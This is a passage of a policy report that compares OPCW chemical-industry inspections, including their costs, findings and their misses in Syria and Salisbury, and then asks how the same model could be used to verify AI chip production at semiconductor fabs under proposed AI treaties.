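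The table sets the 1993 expectations beside these costs and the OPCW's later figures.

| | Expected in 1993 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on a typical team | 6 to 10 | 2 to 4 |
| Chemical plants open to inspection worldwide | More than 25,000 | 5,072 plant sites at the end of 2024, some with several plants |
| Inspections a year | At most a few thousand, including military sites | 200 at industrial sites in 2024 |
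| Cost to the inspected company | $10,000 in the first US trial; $200,000 to $500,000 at the most difficult sites | $6,000 to $107,000 at the first seven US companies |

Even the most expensive of the seven inspections cost about half the low end of the Pentagon's range, but the Pentagon was describing unusually sensitive sites. The seven figures are also hard to compare because the government had not told companies what to count, and its auditors did not check the totals. One company included the cost of its original declaration and of briefing executives at headquarters. Others counted only costs from the notification to the inspectors' departure. One company shut down production for safety reasons and included the lost business in its total, while the others kept running.

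These seven companies handled Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals, which require the longest inspections, so Brock expected visits to other plants to cost less. He was less confident that costs would fall with practice, except at sites that inspectors visited often. Visits to an OCPF are now decades apart on average, so hardly anyone who prepared for one inspection will still work there at the next.

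Inspections cost the industry as a whole very little compared with its sales. Even if the United States received its yearly maximum of 20 inspections at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, and each cost $107,000, the total would be about $2.1 million. American chemical companies shipped goods worth $292 billion in 1991, so the inspections would cost them about $7 per $1 million of sales. This leaves out Schedule 2 inspections and the yearly declarations, which many more companies must prepare. The largest companies told the Office of Technology Assessment that they expected no significant increase in staff or compliance costs.

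### Reputation, trade and cheap rules

Low costs help explain why companies stayed with the treaty, but not why they first backed it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association began supporting a ban in 1978, 14 years before negotiators finished the text, when nobody could know what an inspection would cost. Its support was conditional, however. One analyst quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment expected the industry to accept the treaty only if governments wrote the inspection procedures carefully and followed them scrupulously.

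Trade gave companies a more direct financial interest. The Convention restricts sales of listed chemicals to countries that have not joined. For three years, members could still supply Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members if the buyer's government certified the use. In April 2000, the Convention banned that trade. A British maker of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, can therefore sell it to Brazil, which is a member, but not to Egypt, which is not. If the United States had stayed out, its companies would have been unable to sell these chemicals to member countries or buy from them.

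The treaty also promised easier trade among members. The United States already strictly controlled chemical exports to some countries, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that aligning these controls with the Convention could eventually loosen them. It called this a strong incentive for the industry, though one that would probably take several years to materialise.

But the trade ban covers a small part of the business. Most inspectable sites are OCPFs, which make unlisted chemicals, and the Convention doesn't restrict exports of those. Accepting inspections therefore didn't protect their owners' sales of those products. Some owners may have cared about the ban because they also make listed chemicals elsewhere, but it probably mattered more in getting the United States to ratify than in winning the industry's initial support.

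Concern for reputation fits the timing better. It already motivated the association in 1978, and it grew stronger as Iraq's attacks drew attention to the companies that had supplied the materials. By 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment thought American producers were unlikely to oppose ratification openly because the public so strongly favoured a ban.

Inspections also carried a risk to companies' reputations. One industry official told the General Accounting Office that the worst case would be a small technical error leading to a headline that the company had failed a chemical weapons inspection. Some companies kept quiet about their inspections, and others told their neighbours beforehand. According to Brock, none of those interviewed reported bad publicity.

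### The failed biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspections. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits. One proposal from the late 1990s would have covered some plants solely because of the size of their fermenters, the tanks in which companies grow microbes. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a similar approach to OCPFs.

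In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would do little to expose or deter violators and would endanger defence secrets and confidential business information. The other governments did not go ahead without the United States. *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* (2025), by Clapham and Hotchkiss, two OPCW officials, notes that the biological treaty still has no body to implement it.

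Drug companies would have hosted many of the visits. Much like the chemical companies a decade earlier, they feared for their trade secrets, costs and public image. They had a stronger case on secrecy than the chemical companies did. Brock explained that a sample of a drug company's product might be enough to give a competitor an advantage. A stolen microbe may be worth even more than a stolen chemical, because a competitor can grow more of it.

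Drug companies already accept some inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention because many of their plants are "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs). These inspections mainly concern chemical synthesis, so they reveal less about living cultures than inspections under the biological protocol would. Still, the first American companies inspected under the Convention believed they had protected their secrets while satisfying the inspectors. Concern about secrecy made the biological protocol harder to accept without ruling out inspections.

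Differences in organisation do not explain the outcome either. Drug companies also had trade associations, and a well-organised industry can use its influence to block a treaty as easily as to improve one. The chemical companies did have a single association for most of American capacity and an international forum with direct access to the negotiators. The biological protocol would also have affected agriculture, brewing and parts of the chemical industry, which made a common position harder to reach.

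The chemical and drug industries differed most in what they stood to lose by refusing inspections. Weapons that buyers had made from the chemical industry's ordinary products killed people during the negotiations, and the public knew it. Drug companies faced no comparable scandal. American chemical companies would also have lost part of their trade if the United States had stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, because members may not sell certain listed chemicals to nonmembers. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such list, and the United States remained a member after it rejected the protocol.

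The contrast supports the view that chemical companies accepted inspections because refusing would have hurt them more, mainly in reputation but also in trade. Cheap and predictable inspections made agreement tolerable. Chipmakers would need a comparable reason to agree, since a promise of light inspections may not be enough on its own.

Two cases are too few to settle the question, especially since the American government's position also differed between them. It wanted the chemical treaty but rejected the biological protocol, partly to protect its own defence work. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, military secrets had caused far more difficulty than commercial ones even in the chemical talks. A government determined to have a biological protocol might have persuaded the drug companies or overruled them.

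## What have the inspections found, and what have they missed?

Inspectors have found many mistakes in declarations, but no public record shows that a routine inspection of a commercial plant has exposed a chemical weapons programme. The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). During the same years, Syria concealed part of its chemical weapons programme, and attackers poisoned people with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Both cases point to state programmes outside commercial industry.

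### How many inspections take place

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2025, the same number as in 2024, according to the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Inspectors visited 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 130 OCPFs, in 39 countries. At its pre-pandemic rate of 241 a year, the OPCW would have made 528 more inspections between 2020 and 2025, more than two years' work at that rate.

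States Parties approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. For 2026, they allocated €33.2 million of the OPCW's €82.9 million budget to verification of all kinds. In March 2026, the Director-General warned that the year's inspection plan might not be feasible because of worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries. By then, inspectors had completed 45 of the 210, slightly ahead of an even pace. Late payments by governments are another constraint. Thirty-two governments were behind on their contributions in November 2025, and late payments that year forced the OPCW to take €3 million from its reserves.

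The 200 inspections in 2024 took 2,223 inspector-days, about a year of full-time fieldwork for ten people. That averages less than half an inspector-day for each of the 5,072 inspectable sites.

The OPCW saves on travel by sending some teams to a second plant before they go home. It organised 54 of these combined trips in 2024, 42 of them within a single country. Non-routine missions, such as those in Syria, took another 820 inspector-days that year, more than all 42 Schedule 2 inspections together.

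### Mistakes in declarations

The OPCW gave these totals for its 200 industry inspections in 2024.

| Result | Meaning | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Inspectors could not reach a conclusion about compliance | 0 |
| Issue requiring further attention | A substantial error that the government must follow up | 11 |
| Recommendation to give further information | Smaller errors or gaps that the government can correct in its next declaration | 108 |
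| Site not open to inspection | A declaration error had put an OCPF on the list | 3 |

One inspection can produce both an issue and a recommendation, so somewhere between 81 and 92 of the 200 produced neither.

The 11 issues are the closest thing in these figures to a warning sign, because a diversion might first show up as an issue such as a badly wrong production figure. The OPCW's annual report gives the number of issues but doesn't name the plants or describe the errors. Inspection reports are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the 11 governments had made clerical mistakes or done something worse.

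The inspectors reported no uncertainties, which means they thought they had seen enough at every site to reach a conclusion. This doesn't show how thoroughly they checked, and they took samples in only six of the 200 inspections.

The three OCPFs that turned out not to be inspectable were about 2 per cent of the 137 that inspectors visited. If the same share held for all 4,441 OCPFs on the list, about 100 would be there by mistake. Inspectors discover these errors when they arrive, but they can't find plants that a government has left off the list in this way, because only listed plants can be selected for inspection.

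Britain, for example, has a clean recent record. Its Schedule 2 sites, Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs received 149 inspections between 1997 and 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025, inspectors visited three British OCPFs, took samples at one of them and left no unresolved issues. The department describes verification as a "confidence-building measure" that helps governments show they are meeting their obligations. A short, cooperative visit can serve that purpose well even if it is unlikely to catch a determined cheat.

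### Trade figures that don't match

The OPCW can check declarations without a visit by comparing reported imports with reported exports. For 2023, governments reported 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member countries. The importer's and exporter's figures disagreed for seven in ten of the transfers above the declaration threshold, and the discrepancies involved 89 countries.

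Reports of Schedule 1 transfers match much better than those for Schedules 2 and 3. Governments reported 29 Schedule 1 transfers for 2023, and both the sending and receiving governments had notified and declared 28 of them. These shipments are few and normally very small, and both governments have to notify the OPCW in advance, so they have a reason to compare their figures early. The contrast suggests that most mismatches in Schedules 2 and 3 come from loose reporting rather than theft.

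Inaccurate reporting still makes diversion harder to detect, because a government's false figure for an imported chemical could be hidden among hundreds of innocent mismatches. The quantities are also large. For 2023, governments reported transfers of about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. If 1 per cent of the Schedule 3 trade were diverted, that would be about 5,700 tonnes.

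Late declarations delay all these comparisons. Only 72 States Parties met the 31 March 2026 deadline for declaring their 2025 activities, compared with 76 the year before, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Delays vary widely. Among the declarations covering 2024, Belgium's was one day late and Kuwait's was almost a year late.

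### Two explanations for the clean record

Inspectors have found no weapons programme in commercial plants, and the published results are consistent with two explanations. Supporters can argue that no such programme exists, partly because inspections deter governments from starting one. Sceptics can answer that inspectors visit too rarely and too briefly to catch a careful cheat.

The clean record is stronger evidence of compliance if inspectors are likely to notice cheating at a plant where it is happening, but nobody knows how likely that is. For several assumed probabilities, the table below shows how many of the 4,891 inspections could have been at cheating plants with at least a 5 per cent chance that inspectors caught none of them.

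| Chance of catching a cheating plant on one visit | Visits to cheating plants that could have gone undetected | Share of all inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.02% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.08% |
| 10% | 28 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 298 | 6% |

The record is strong evidence that hardly any of the inspected plants were cheating, if inspectors are good at spotting it. If they would catch only one cheating plant in 100, they could have visited nearly 300 cheating plants without catching one. This calculation assumes that every visit to a cheating plant has the same, independent chance of catching it, and it covers only plants that governments have declared.

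At the 2024 rate, an average OCPF has about a 3 per cent chance of being inspected in any one year. If a government made weapons precursors at such a plant for five years, and each inspection had a 50 per cent chance of exposing the activity, the risk of discovery through routine inspections would be about 7.5 per cent over that period.

A risk of that size may still deter a government from making weapons in a commercial plant. If caught, it could face sanctions or worse, and it would have to involve the company's managers, operators and bookkeepers, any of whom might talk. But it could instead build a secret plant, which routine inspectors would never visit. Inspections may therefore do more to push weapons production out of commercial plants than to stop it. That would still be useful, because the government would have to pay for a separate plant, hide its construction and buy equipment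 without a commercial explanation.

The known cases fit this account only loosely. Syria used military bases and a state research centre, but it built its programme before it joined the Convention, so it had no industry inspections to avoid. Its choice of sites therefore doesn't show that inspections work as a deterrent.

States Parties could get better evidence from blind tests, in which a few volunteer companies would stage a harmless undeclared production run without inspectors knowing which plants were taking part. If inspectors missed all ten of ten staged runs, their chance of catching one would very probably be below 26 per cent. The trial inspections of the 1980s and 1990s did not test whether inspectors could catch undeclared production, because the host companies had nothing to hide. A blind test would require a government to deliberately submit a false declaration, so States Parties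 would first have to agree to an exception.

The OPCW could also choose some of its yearly inspections at random for much closer scrutiny, with sampling, more inspectors and a longer stay. If these inspections found serious problems much more often than ordinary visits do, ordinary visits would be missing things, but the clean record would deserve more trust if they found problems no more often.

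Neither method would show whether a compliant government had been deterred or had never wanted chemical weapons. That would require evidence of what officials considered and rejected. Some may come from Syria, where the new authorities gave the OPCW 34 boxes of documents, more than 50,000 pages, in January 2026, and inspectors have interviewed experts from the old weapons programme. If Syrian officials considered using commercial plants after 2013 and decided against it because of inspections, that would be direct evidence of deterrence, but only from one country with a small chemical industry.

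### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Convention in the autumn of 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared a chemical weapons programme, and an international operation removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. In January 2016, the OPCW verified that this operation had destroyed all the weapons Syria had declared.

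Syria's declaration was incomplete, and the OPCW suspected this early on. Since 2014, a special team has checked Syria's declarations against documents, samples and interviews, and has raised 26 issues with the Syrian government. These involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that inspectors have been unable to verify. By the end of 2024, the team had resolved seven of the issues, and Syria had amended its original declaration 20 times in response to the team's questions.

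More has come out since President Bashar al-Assad fled the country on 8 December 2024. The table shows how the main findings emerged.

| What emerged | How it emerged |
|---|---|
| One weapons production facility, four research and development facilities, work on six further chemical agents and a substantial number of munitions | Syria added them to its declaration in response to the OPCW's questions, between 2014 and 2024 |
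| A Schedule 2 chemical that Syria has not adequately explained | Inspectors detected it at a state research centre in November 2018 |
| More than 100 locations that may have had a role in the weapons programme | The OPCW compiled information about them and began visiting them in March 2025 |
| Signs of chemical warfare agents at two undeclared locations | Inspectors took samples there after Assad's fall |
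| 75 undeclared gas cylinders that might count as chemical weapons | Experts from the old programme told the OPCW about them in August 2025 |
| Further facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites | The new government added them to Syria's declaration in June 2026 |

Inspectors had far stronger rights at the research centre than at any commercial plant. Under a 2016 Executive Council decision, they were to inspect two of its sites, Barzah and Jamrayah, twice a year. They could take samples and enter every room in every building. At Barzah in 2018, they detected a chemical from a group that includes both precursors and breakdown products of nerve agents.

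Six years later, the OPCW still could not close the case because Syria had not given it enough technical information. In 2022, inspectors noticed another dual-use chemical at the centre, and in 2024 Syria again provided no new information about it. Sampling gave the inspectors good reason to be suspicious, but they could not force the government to explain what they had found.

In July 2025, the Director-General said the OPCW had "no doubt" that Syria's former government had tried to mislead it. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025) describes the attempt as unsuccessful. It failed in the sense that the OPCW never accepted Syria's declaration as complete, but the OPCW's doubts did not stop the government from keeping undeclared parts of its programme or from using chemical weapons.

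OPCW investigators have attributed several attacks to Syrian government forces. In January 2026, they concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The attack injured 35 people and affected dozens more. It was the seventh incident they had investigated. Their previous report blamed the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack.

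The cylinder in Kafr Zeita contained chlorine, which is on none of the Schedules. Syria's weapons sites were outside commercial industry, but the gas for some of its attacks could have come from a normal supplier. Routine industry inspections would not have detected this, because inspectors do not track chlorine.

The new government has been much more cooperative, but inspectors still struggle to find out what the old one had. By March 2026, they had visited 20 locations, some more than once, and collected 19 samples and about 6,000 documents. They had judged that at least two locations might have to be declared. Many of the remaining sites are dangerous to enter because of mines, unexploded bombs or damaged buildings.

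The 75 cylinders show how quickly evidence can disappear. The OPCW learned about them in August 2025 and planned a visit to the military base near Aleppo where they were stored, but poor security delayed the visit. The OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to leave the cylinders in place. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, they found 14 large, empty storage containers and no cylinders. Syrian officials said someone had removed the cylinders on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Inspectors saw pieces there that may have come from the cylinders, and Syria opened an investigation.

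The loss of the old programme's records and staff adds to the problem. Lennie Phillips, who joined the OPCW as an inspector in 2008, led its investigations of alleged attacks in Syria from 2015 to 2017. He told the UN Security Council that the investigations had made clear that Assad's officials had not declared everything, and warned that the same officials should now be treated with great scepticism. He said they had misled inspectors for more than ten years and had an interest in prolonging the work (Rev transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026).

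Russia disputes much of this history. At the same meeting, its representative accused the OPCW of searching for "supposedly concealed" parts of the old programme in order to blame Assad's government for chemical attacks. He also said that investigators had broken the chain of custody (the record of who has handled a piece of evidence) for the Kafr Zeita cylinder. If he is right, that would weaken the findings about one attack, but it would not explain the undeclared facilities that Assad's own government added to its declaration, or the traces of chemical agents that inspectors found after his fall.

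On 15 June 2026, the new Syrian government again amended Syria's chemical weapons declaration. According to the Syrian Network for Human Rights, the amendment confirmed the OPCW's long-standing view that Assad's declaration was neither accurate nor complete. Two weeks later, 19 of the 26 issues with the declaration were still open, the same number as at the end of 2024.

States Parties nevertheless moved to restore Syria's rights in the OPCW, which they had suspended in 2021. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026) that the Council had adopted the decision on 9 July, with 66 co-sponsors. SNHR notes that Syria had not fully met the conditions set in 2021. Work to eliminate the Syrian programme continues, and the Sussex Harvard Information Bank lists the Director-General's 156th progress report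 on it, dated 24 September 2026.

Inspectors in Syria established that the government's declaration was wrong long before they could find out what was missing from it. They compared the government's account with samples, documents and witness statements, and returned to the same questions for years. They got wide access to undeclared sites only after the government fell.

### Salisbury and other poisonings

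In March 2018, the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury. British scientists identified a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. Britain asked the OPCW to check the result, and OPCW-designated laboratories confirmed it. That July, Dawn Sturgess died after she was exposed in nearby Amesbury to the same agent, which was in a discarded perfume bottle.

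The OPCW confirmed what the poison was but not who had made it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. In February 2026, Russia was still sending the OPCW notes about the case.

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in September 2017, less than six months before the attack. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction. If Britain is right that Russia was responsible for the attack, Russia had also kept an undeclared capability, which the destruction of the declared stockpile did not reveal.

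Industry inspections had almost no chance of preventing this attack. A perfume bottle holds a few grams of liquid, while a plant does not have to be declared until it makes more than 30 tonnes of a PSF chemical a year. A small government laboratory could make enough nerve agent for an assassination. Novichoks were also not on any of the Schedules in 2018, although using them to poison someone already violated the Convention. States Parties added them to Schedule 1 in a change that took effect in June 2020.

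A similar case arose in February 2026, when five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. This toxin comes from a South American frog, and laboratories have been able to synthesise it since the 1990s. The Director-General described it as more toxic than VX and confirmed that the Convention bans using it to kill. It has little commercial use, so inspectors would not expect to find it at an ordinary plant.

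Soldiers can also misuse chemicals that governments hold legally. The OPCW has visited Ukraine three times at the government's request, and samples from the battlefield contained the tear gas CS. The Convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare, and 137 governments have told the OPCW that they possess such agents. Inspecting the factory that made the CS would not have revealed how an army would use it.

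### The inspection that nobody has requested

A challenge inspection can reach the undeclared sites that routine inspections cannot, whether the suspected site is a chemical plant, a military base or an empty field. The procedure works as follows:

1. The accusing government names the site and explains its suspicion.
2. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention.
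3. The OPCW gives the accused government at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land.
4. The accused government must take the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. They can then monitor the vehicles that leave.
5. It must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival, though it can use managed access.
6. The inspectors have up to 84 hours to do their work.

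Blocking a request for an inspection is difficult because three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31, must vote against it within half a day. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision, and abstaining has the same effect as supporting the inspection.

No government had requested a challenge inspection by late October 2025, more than 28 years after the Convention entered into force. In March 2026, the Director-General reviewed the disputes before the Executive Council, including those over Sudan, Ukraine and Navalny, and did not mention any request for a challenge inspection.

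The likely reasons for this are political. The voting rule can't explain it, because no request has ever reached a vote. A government that accuses another usually has to rely on intelligence, and doing so could reveal its sources. If inspectors then found nothing, the accused government could claim that they had cleared it, even if it had used the four and a half days to clean up. It might also respond with a challenge of its own. The accuser takes these risks alone, though every other government would also benefit from exposing a violation.

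Governments have also found less confrontational options. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists special missions in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and Britain, all carried out under other arrangements. After the Salisbury attack, Britain invited inspectors to examine evidence on its own territory rather than asking them to search for a laboratory in Russia. The inspectors quickly confirmed the identity of the poison but could not show where it had come from.

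Sudan's case shows how little the OPCW can do if governments choose not to make a formal challenge. In June 2025, Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan to respond to allegations that chemical weapons had been used in its civil war. Sudan replied, and the exchange has continued through the Executive Council. The Director-General said in March 2026 that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action and that the Secretariat could not act on its own initiative. Routine inspections could not help either, because Sudan's declaration for 2024 reported no relevant industrial activity, which left inspectors with no plant to visit.

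The same limit applies even when an undeclared site is next to a declared one. In June 2025, an attack hit Shahid Meysami Group facilities in Karaj, Iran, close to a declared site and an OPCW-designated laboratory. The OPCW asked Iran about damage and possible chemical releases, but it had no mandate to inspect the facility that was hit because Iran had not declared it. Inspectors could have gained access through a challenge inspection if another government had requested one.

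The Secretariat trains for such a request, including through exercises with live chemical agents. Its inspectors normally serve for no more than seven years, so it has to keep replacing experienced staff, although States Parties have recently allowed it to rehire former inspectors.

Many governments are not fully prepared for a challenge inspection. At the end of May 2025, 51 States Parties had not named the airport or other entry point that inspectors should use, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use. Only 94 had provided a flight clearance number for unscheduled aircraft or explained how to get one quickly. A dispute over a landing permit could give a government extra hours to remove evidence, even though none of these gaps would entitle it to refuse the inspection.

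## What would fab inspections built on the chemical model look like?

With about as many inspector-days as the OPCW spends on commercial plants, an inspectorate could visit 30 advanced fabs four times a year. If it chose its dates at random, it would have roughly a two-in-three chance of visiting a given fab during a 90-day undeclared run there. Chemical inspectors have a much lower chance of catching an undeclared batch, because they have thousands of plants to cover and a batch can be finished in days.

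These figures depend on assumptions that nobody has tested in a fab. The main proposals for fab inspections leave most of the details open. Those that mention the OPCW do so mainly to show that governments have accepted this kind of inspection before. The most detailed proposal takes its methods from nuclear arms control.

### What the proposals say about fabs

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain why a treaty on AI training might start with factories. They would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers may also learn to spread one training run across many sites. Few companies, however, can make the chips. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the fab, then follow them using cameras or on-chip tracking features.

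Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could learn a lot from a fab's equipment. The latest chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. An inspector who found one would know roughly what kinds of chip the fab could produce. The number of lithography machines, or even the fab's floor area, would put an upper limit on how many chips it could make.

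That limit could be far above what the fab makes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fab has seven EUV machines that can each expose 100 wafers an hour, and that every wafer needs 20 exposures. Running without a break, the fab could finish 7 × 100 × 8,760 ÷ 20 wafers a year, or about 307,000. If it declared 240,000, the gap of 67,000 might be undeclared production, but maintenance and weak demand might also explain it.

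A serious violation could be much smaller than that gap. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, assumed for a rough calculation that a violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. If each wafer yielded 50 working chips, an invented figure, those chips would take 200 to 2,000 wafers, less than 1 per cent of the fab's declared output. Baker based the range on a model that Google trained on about 6,000 chips in 2022. Training runs have grown since then, so a violation might now need more chips.

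Baker also gives the most detailed list of ways to produce chips secretly and ways to detect it.

| Way of cheating | Possible checks |
|---|---|
| Under-reporting output at a declared fab | Instruments on the machines or their power supply; checks on purchases of materials; permanent monitoring of the exits |
| Using undeclared machines at a declared fab | Searches for the machines; checks of the floor plan for secret rooms; checks on purchases; permanent monitoring of the entrances and exits |
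| Building a secret fab | Satellites and other intelligence; checks on suppliers' sales; challenge inspections |

The first two rows describe ways to carry out an undeclared run. Baker presents this system to show that governments could verify chip numbers mainly with methods that have already worked in nuclear arms control, and does not recommend it as policy.

One of those methods is permanent monitoring of a site's perimeter and exits. The United States and the Soviet Union used it at three missile assembly plants, with teams of 30 monitors who lived nearby and never entered the plants. Monitoring 30 fabs with teams of that size would require 900 people. Their job would also be harder, because the missile monitors only had to check objects large enough to hold a missile. Fabs typically move wafers in carriers that hold 25 each, so 200 wafers would fit in eight carriers in a van.

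Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further and draft a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than humans could wipe out humanity. Under their draft, an international technical body would coordinate monitoring of AI chips from fabrication until a declared data centre installs them. Monitoring would also cover the factories that make the chips' high-bandwidth memory and those that test, package and assemble the finished product.

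Under the draft treaty, a fab that the technical body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. But the draft leaves the methods for checking a fab's output, and the precise definition of an AI chip, to an annex that governments would still have to write.

### What they take from the OPCW

Wasil and colleagues cite OPCW plant inspections as a precedent for inspecting fabs. They list the main steps, from the initial tour to the review of records, and note that the intensity of an inspection depends on the risk. They do not work out what a tour or a records check would reveal in a fab. Their summary mentions the three Schedules but not OCPFs, the plants most like fabs.

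Baker refers to the Convention only in passing, for example as the source of the term "challenge inspection". The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues borrows more from it, including its approach to settling disputes and its challenge inspections. For monitoring chip production, however, they cite two nuclear precedents, the perimeter monitoring at missile plants and the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

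The draft treaty's version of the challenge inspection also reverses one of the Convention's most important rules. An OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Under the draft treaty, an inspection would need the agreement of every member of a council initially made up of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own fabs.

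A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem. It proposes a 15-member executive council that could approve a challenge inspection by majority vote. Ten of the seats would rotate among elected members, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the rest. The agency would also have a conference of all members and a technical secretariat, which would give it the same basic structure as the OPCW.

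Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a precedent shows a measure is feasible, not that it will work. The OPCW's history is good evidence that governments will let foreign inspectors into private factories, but much weaker evidence that the inspectors would notice an undeclared run, because no public record shows that OPCW inspectors have ever caught a company making chemical weapons.

### Which fabs to cover and what to declare

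A fab agreement could take its rule on coverage from the rules for OCPFs and most of its other rules from those for Schedule 2. A government would have to declare any fab whose equipment could make AI chips, even if the fab had never made one. Inspectors would visit the fab often and compare detailed production figures with the fab's records.

| Element | Closest rule in the Convention | Possible rule for fabs |
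|---|---|---|
| Coverage | OCPF: what the plant could make | Every fab able to make chips at or beyond an agreed process node |
| Declaration | Schedule 2: quantities and plans for each chemical | Wafers and chips made and planned, by product |
| Choice of sites | Schedule 2: more visits to riskier sites | Every fab, on random dates |
| Notice | Schedule 2: at least 48 hours | 24 hours or less |
| Access | Schedule 2: facility agreement and access to records by right | The same, with managed access to protect chip designs |
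| Report | All categories: preliminary findings within 24 hours | The same, comparing declared and verified wafer numbers |
| Undeclared sites | Challenge inspection | Challenge inspection |

This set of rules applies the Convention's rules to a fab, with changes where chip production seems to call for them. None of the proposals contains this set.

The threshold would decide how many fabs the agreement covered. A rule based on EUV machines would be easy to check because the machines are large and come from one supplier. But it would miss fabs that make AI chips with older lithography machines, as some in China do. Scher and colleagues count any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or better as advanced. That threshold would cover many more fabs, including plenty that make no AI chips.

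A fab declaration would need detailed production figures, like one for Schedule 2. An invented example might read as follows.

| Item | Declaration for one fab |
|---|---|
| Site | Address, building numbers and floor plan |
| Process nodes | 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre |
| Capacity | 25,000 wafers a month |
| Key equipment | Seven EUV machines, with serial numbers |
| AI chips made last year | 3 million chips from 60,000 wafers, listed by product |
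| Other chips made last year | 180,000 wafers, listed by type |
| AI chips planned for next year | 72,000 wafers, with start dates |

The Convention's rule that governments must announce extra Schedule 2 campaigns five days ahead would be more useful for fabs than for chemical plants. A chemical plant may finish a batch before inspectors can get there, but wafers stay in a fab for weeks or months after production starts, so inspectors would have plenty of time to visit an announced extra run. If they found undeclared AI chips in production, the failure to declare them would itself be a violation.

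Declarations from other factories could help expose a false declaration by a fab. Current AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from two or three companies, according to Scher and colleagues. If packaging plants bought enough memory for 3.1 million AI chips but the fabs declared only 3 million, inspectors could ask where the other 100,000 came from, much as OPCW inspectors do with raw materials. A government could still conceal the extra chips if it had stockpiled memory or also controlled a memory factory.

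As under the Convention, companies would report to their governments, which would report to the inspectorate. Scher and colleagues estimate that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. But many governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it would need a special arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the one it has with the IAEA. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

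### Notice and access

With so few sites, the inspectorate could choose inspection dates at random instead of choosing plants at random. It would have to drop the Convention's limit of two routine inspections a year at a commercial site, as well as the national cap, which would allow a country with 15 fabs fewer than four visits a year in total.

The Convention's notice periods might also be too long. An operator could not finish a 90-day run in 48 hours, but it could take the wafers off the line. Even 2,000 wafers would fit in 80 carriers. Moving them would leave a gap in the machines' logs and could damage some wafers, because certain production steps have to follow each other within hours. A government might still accept those losses to avoid discovery.

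Nuclear inspectors sometimes get much faster access. Baker notes that countries with an Additional Protocol, a stronger form of IAEA inspection agreement, must admit inspectors to declared nuclear sites at two hours' notice for some visits. An inspectorate could make similarly fast visits to fabs by stationing staff nearby. If inspectors had to fly in, the host government would learn of a visit when they applied for visas or landed, even if the official notice period were shorter.

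On site, they would work mainly with three types of evidence:

- Wafer records show how many wafers entered production, what product each was supposed to become and where it went.
- Tool logs show what each machine processed and when, so they can reveal work that is missing from the wafer records.
- Chip samples show whether the circuits on a wafer match the product named in its records.

Inspectors could also talk to staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to help verify a wide range of claims, including those about chip production.

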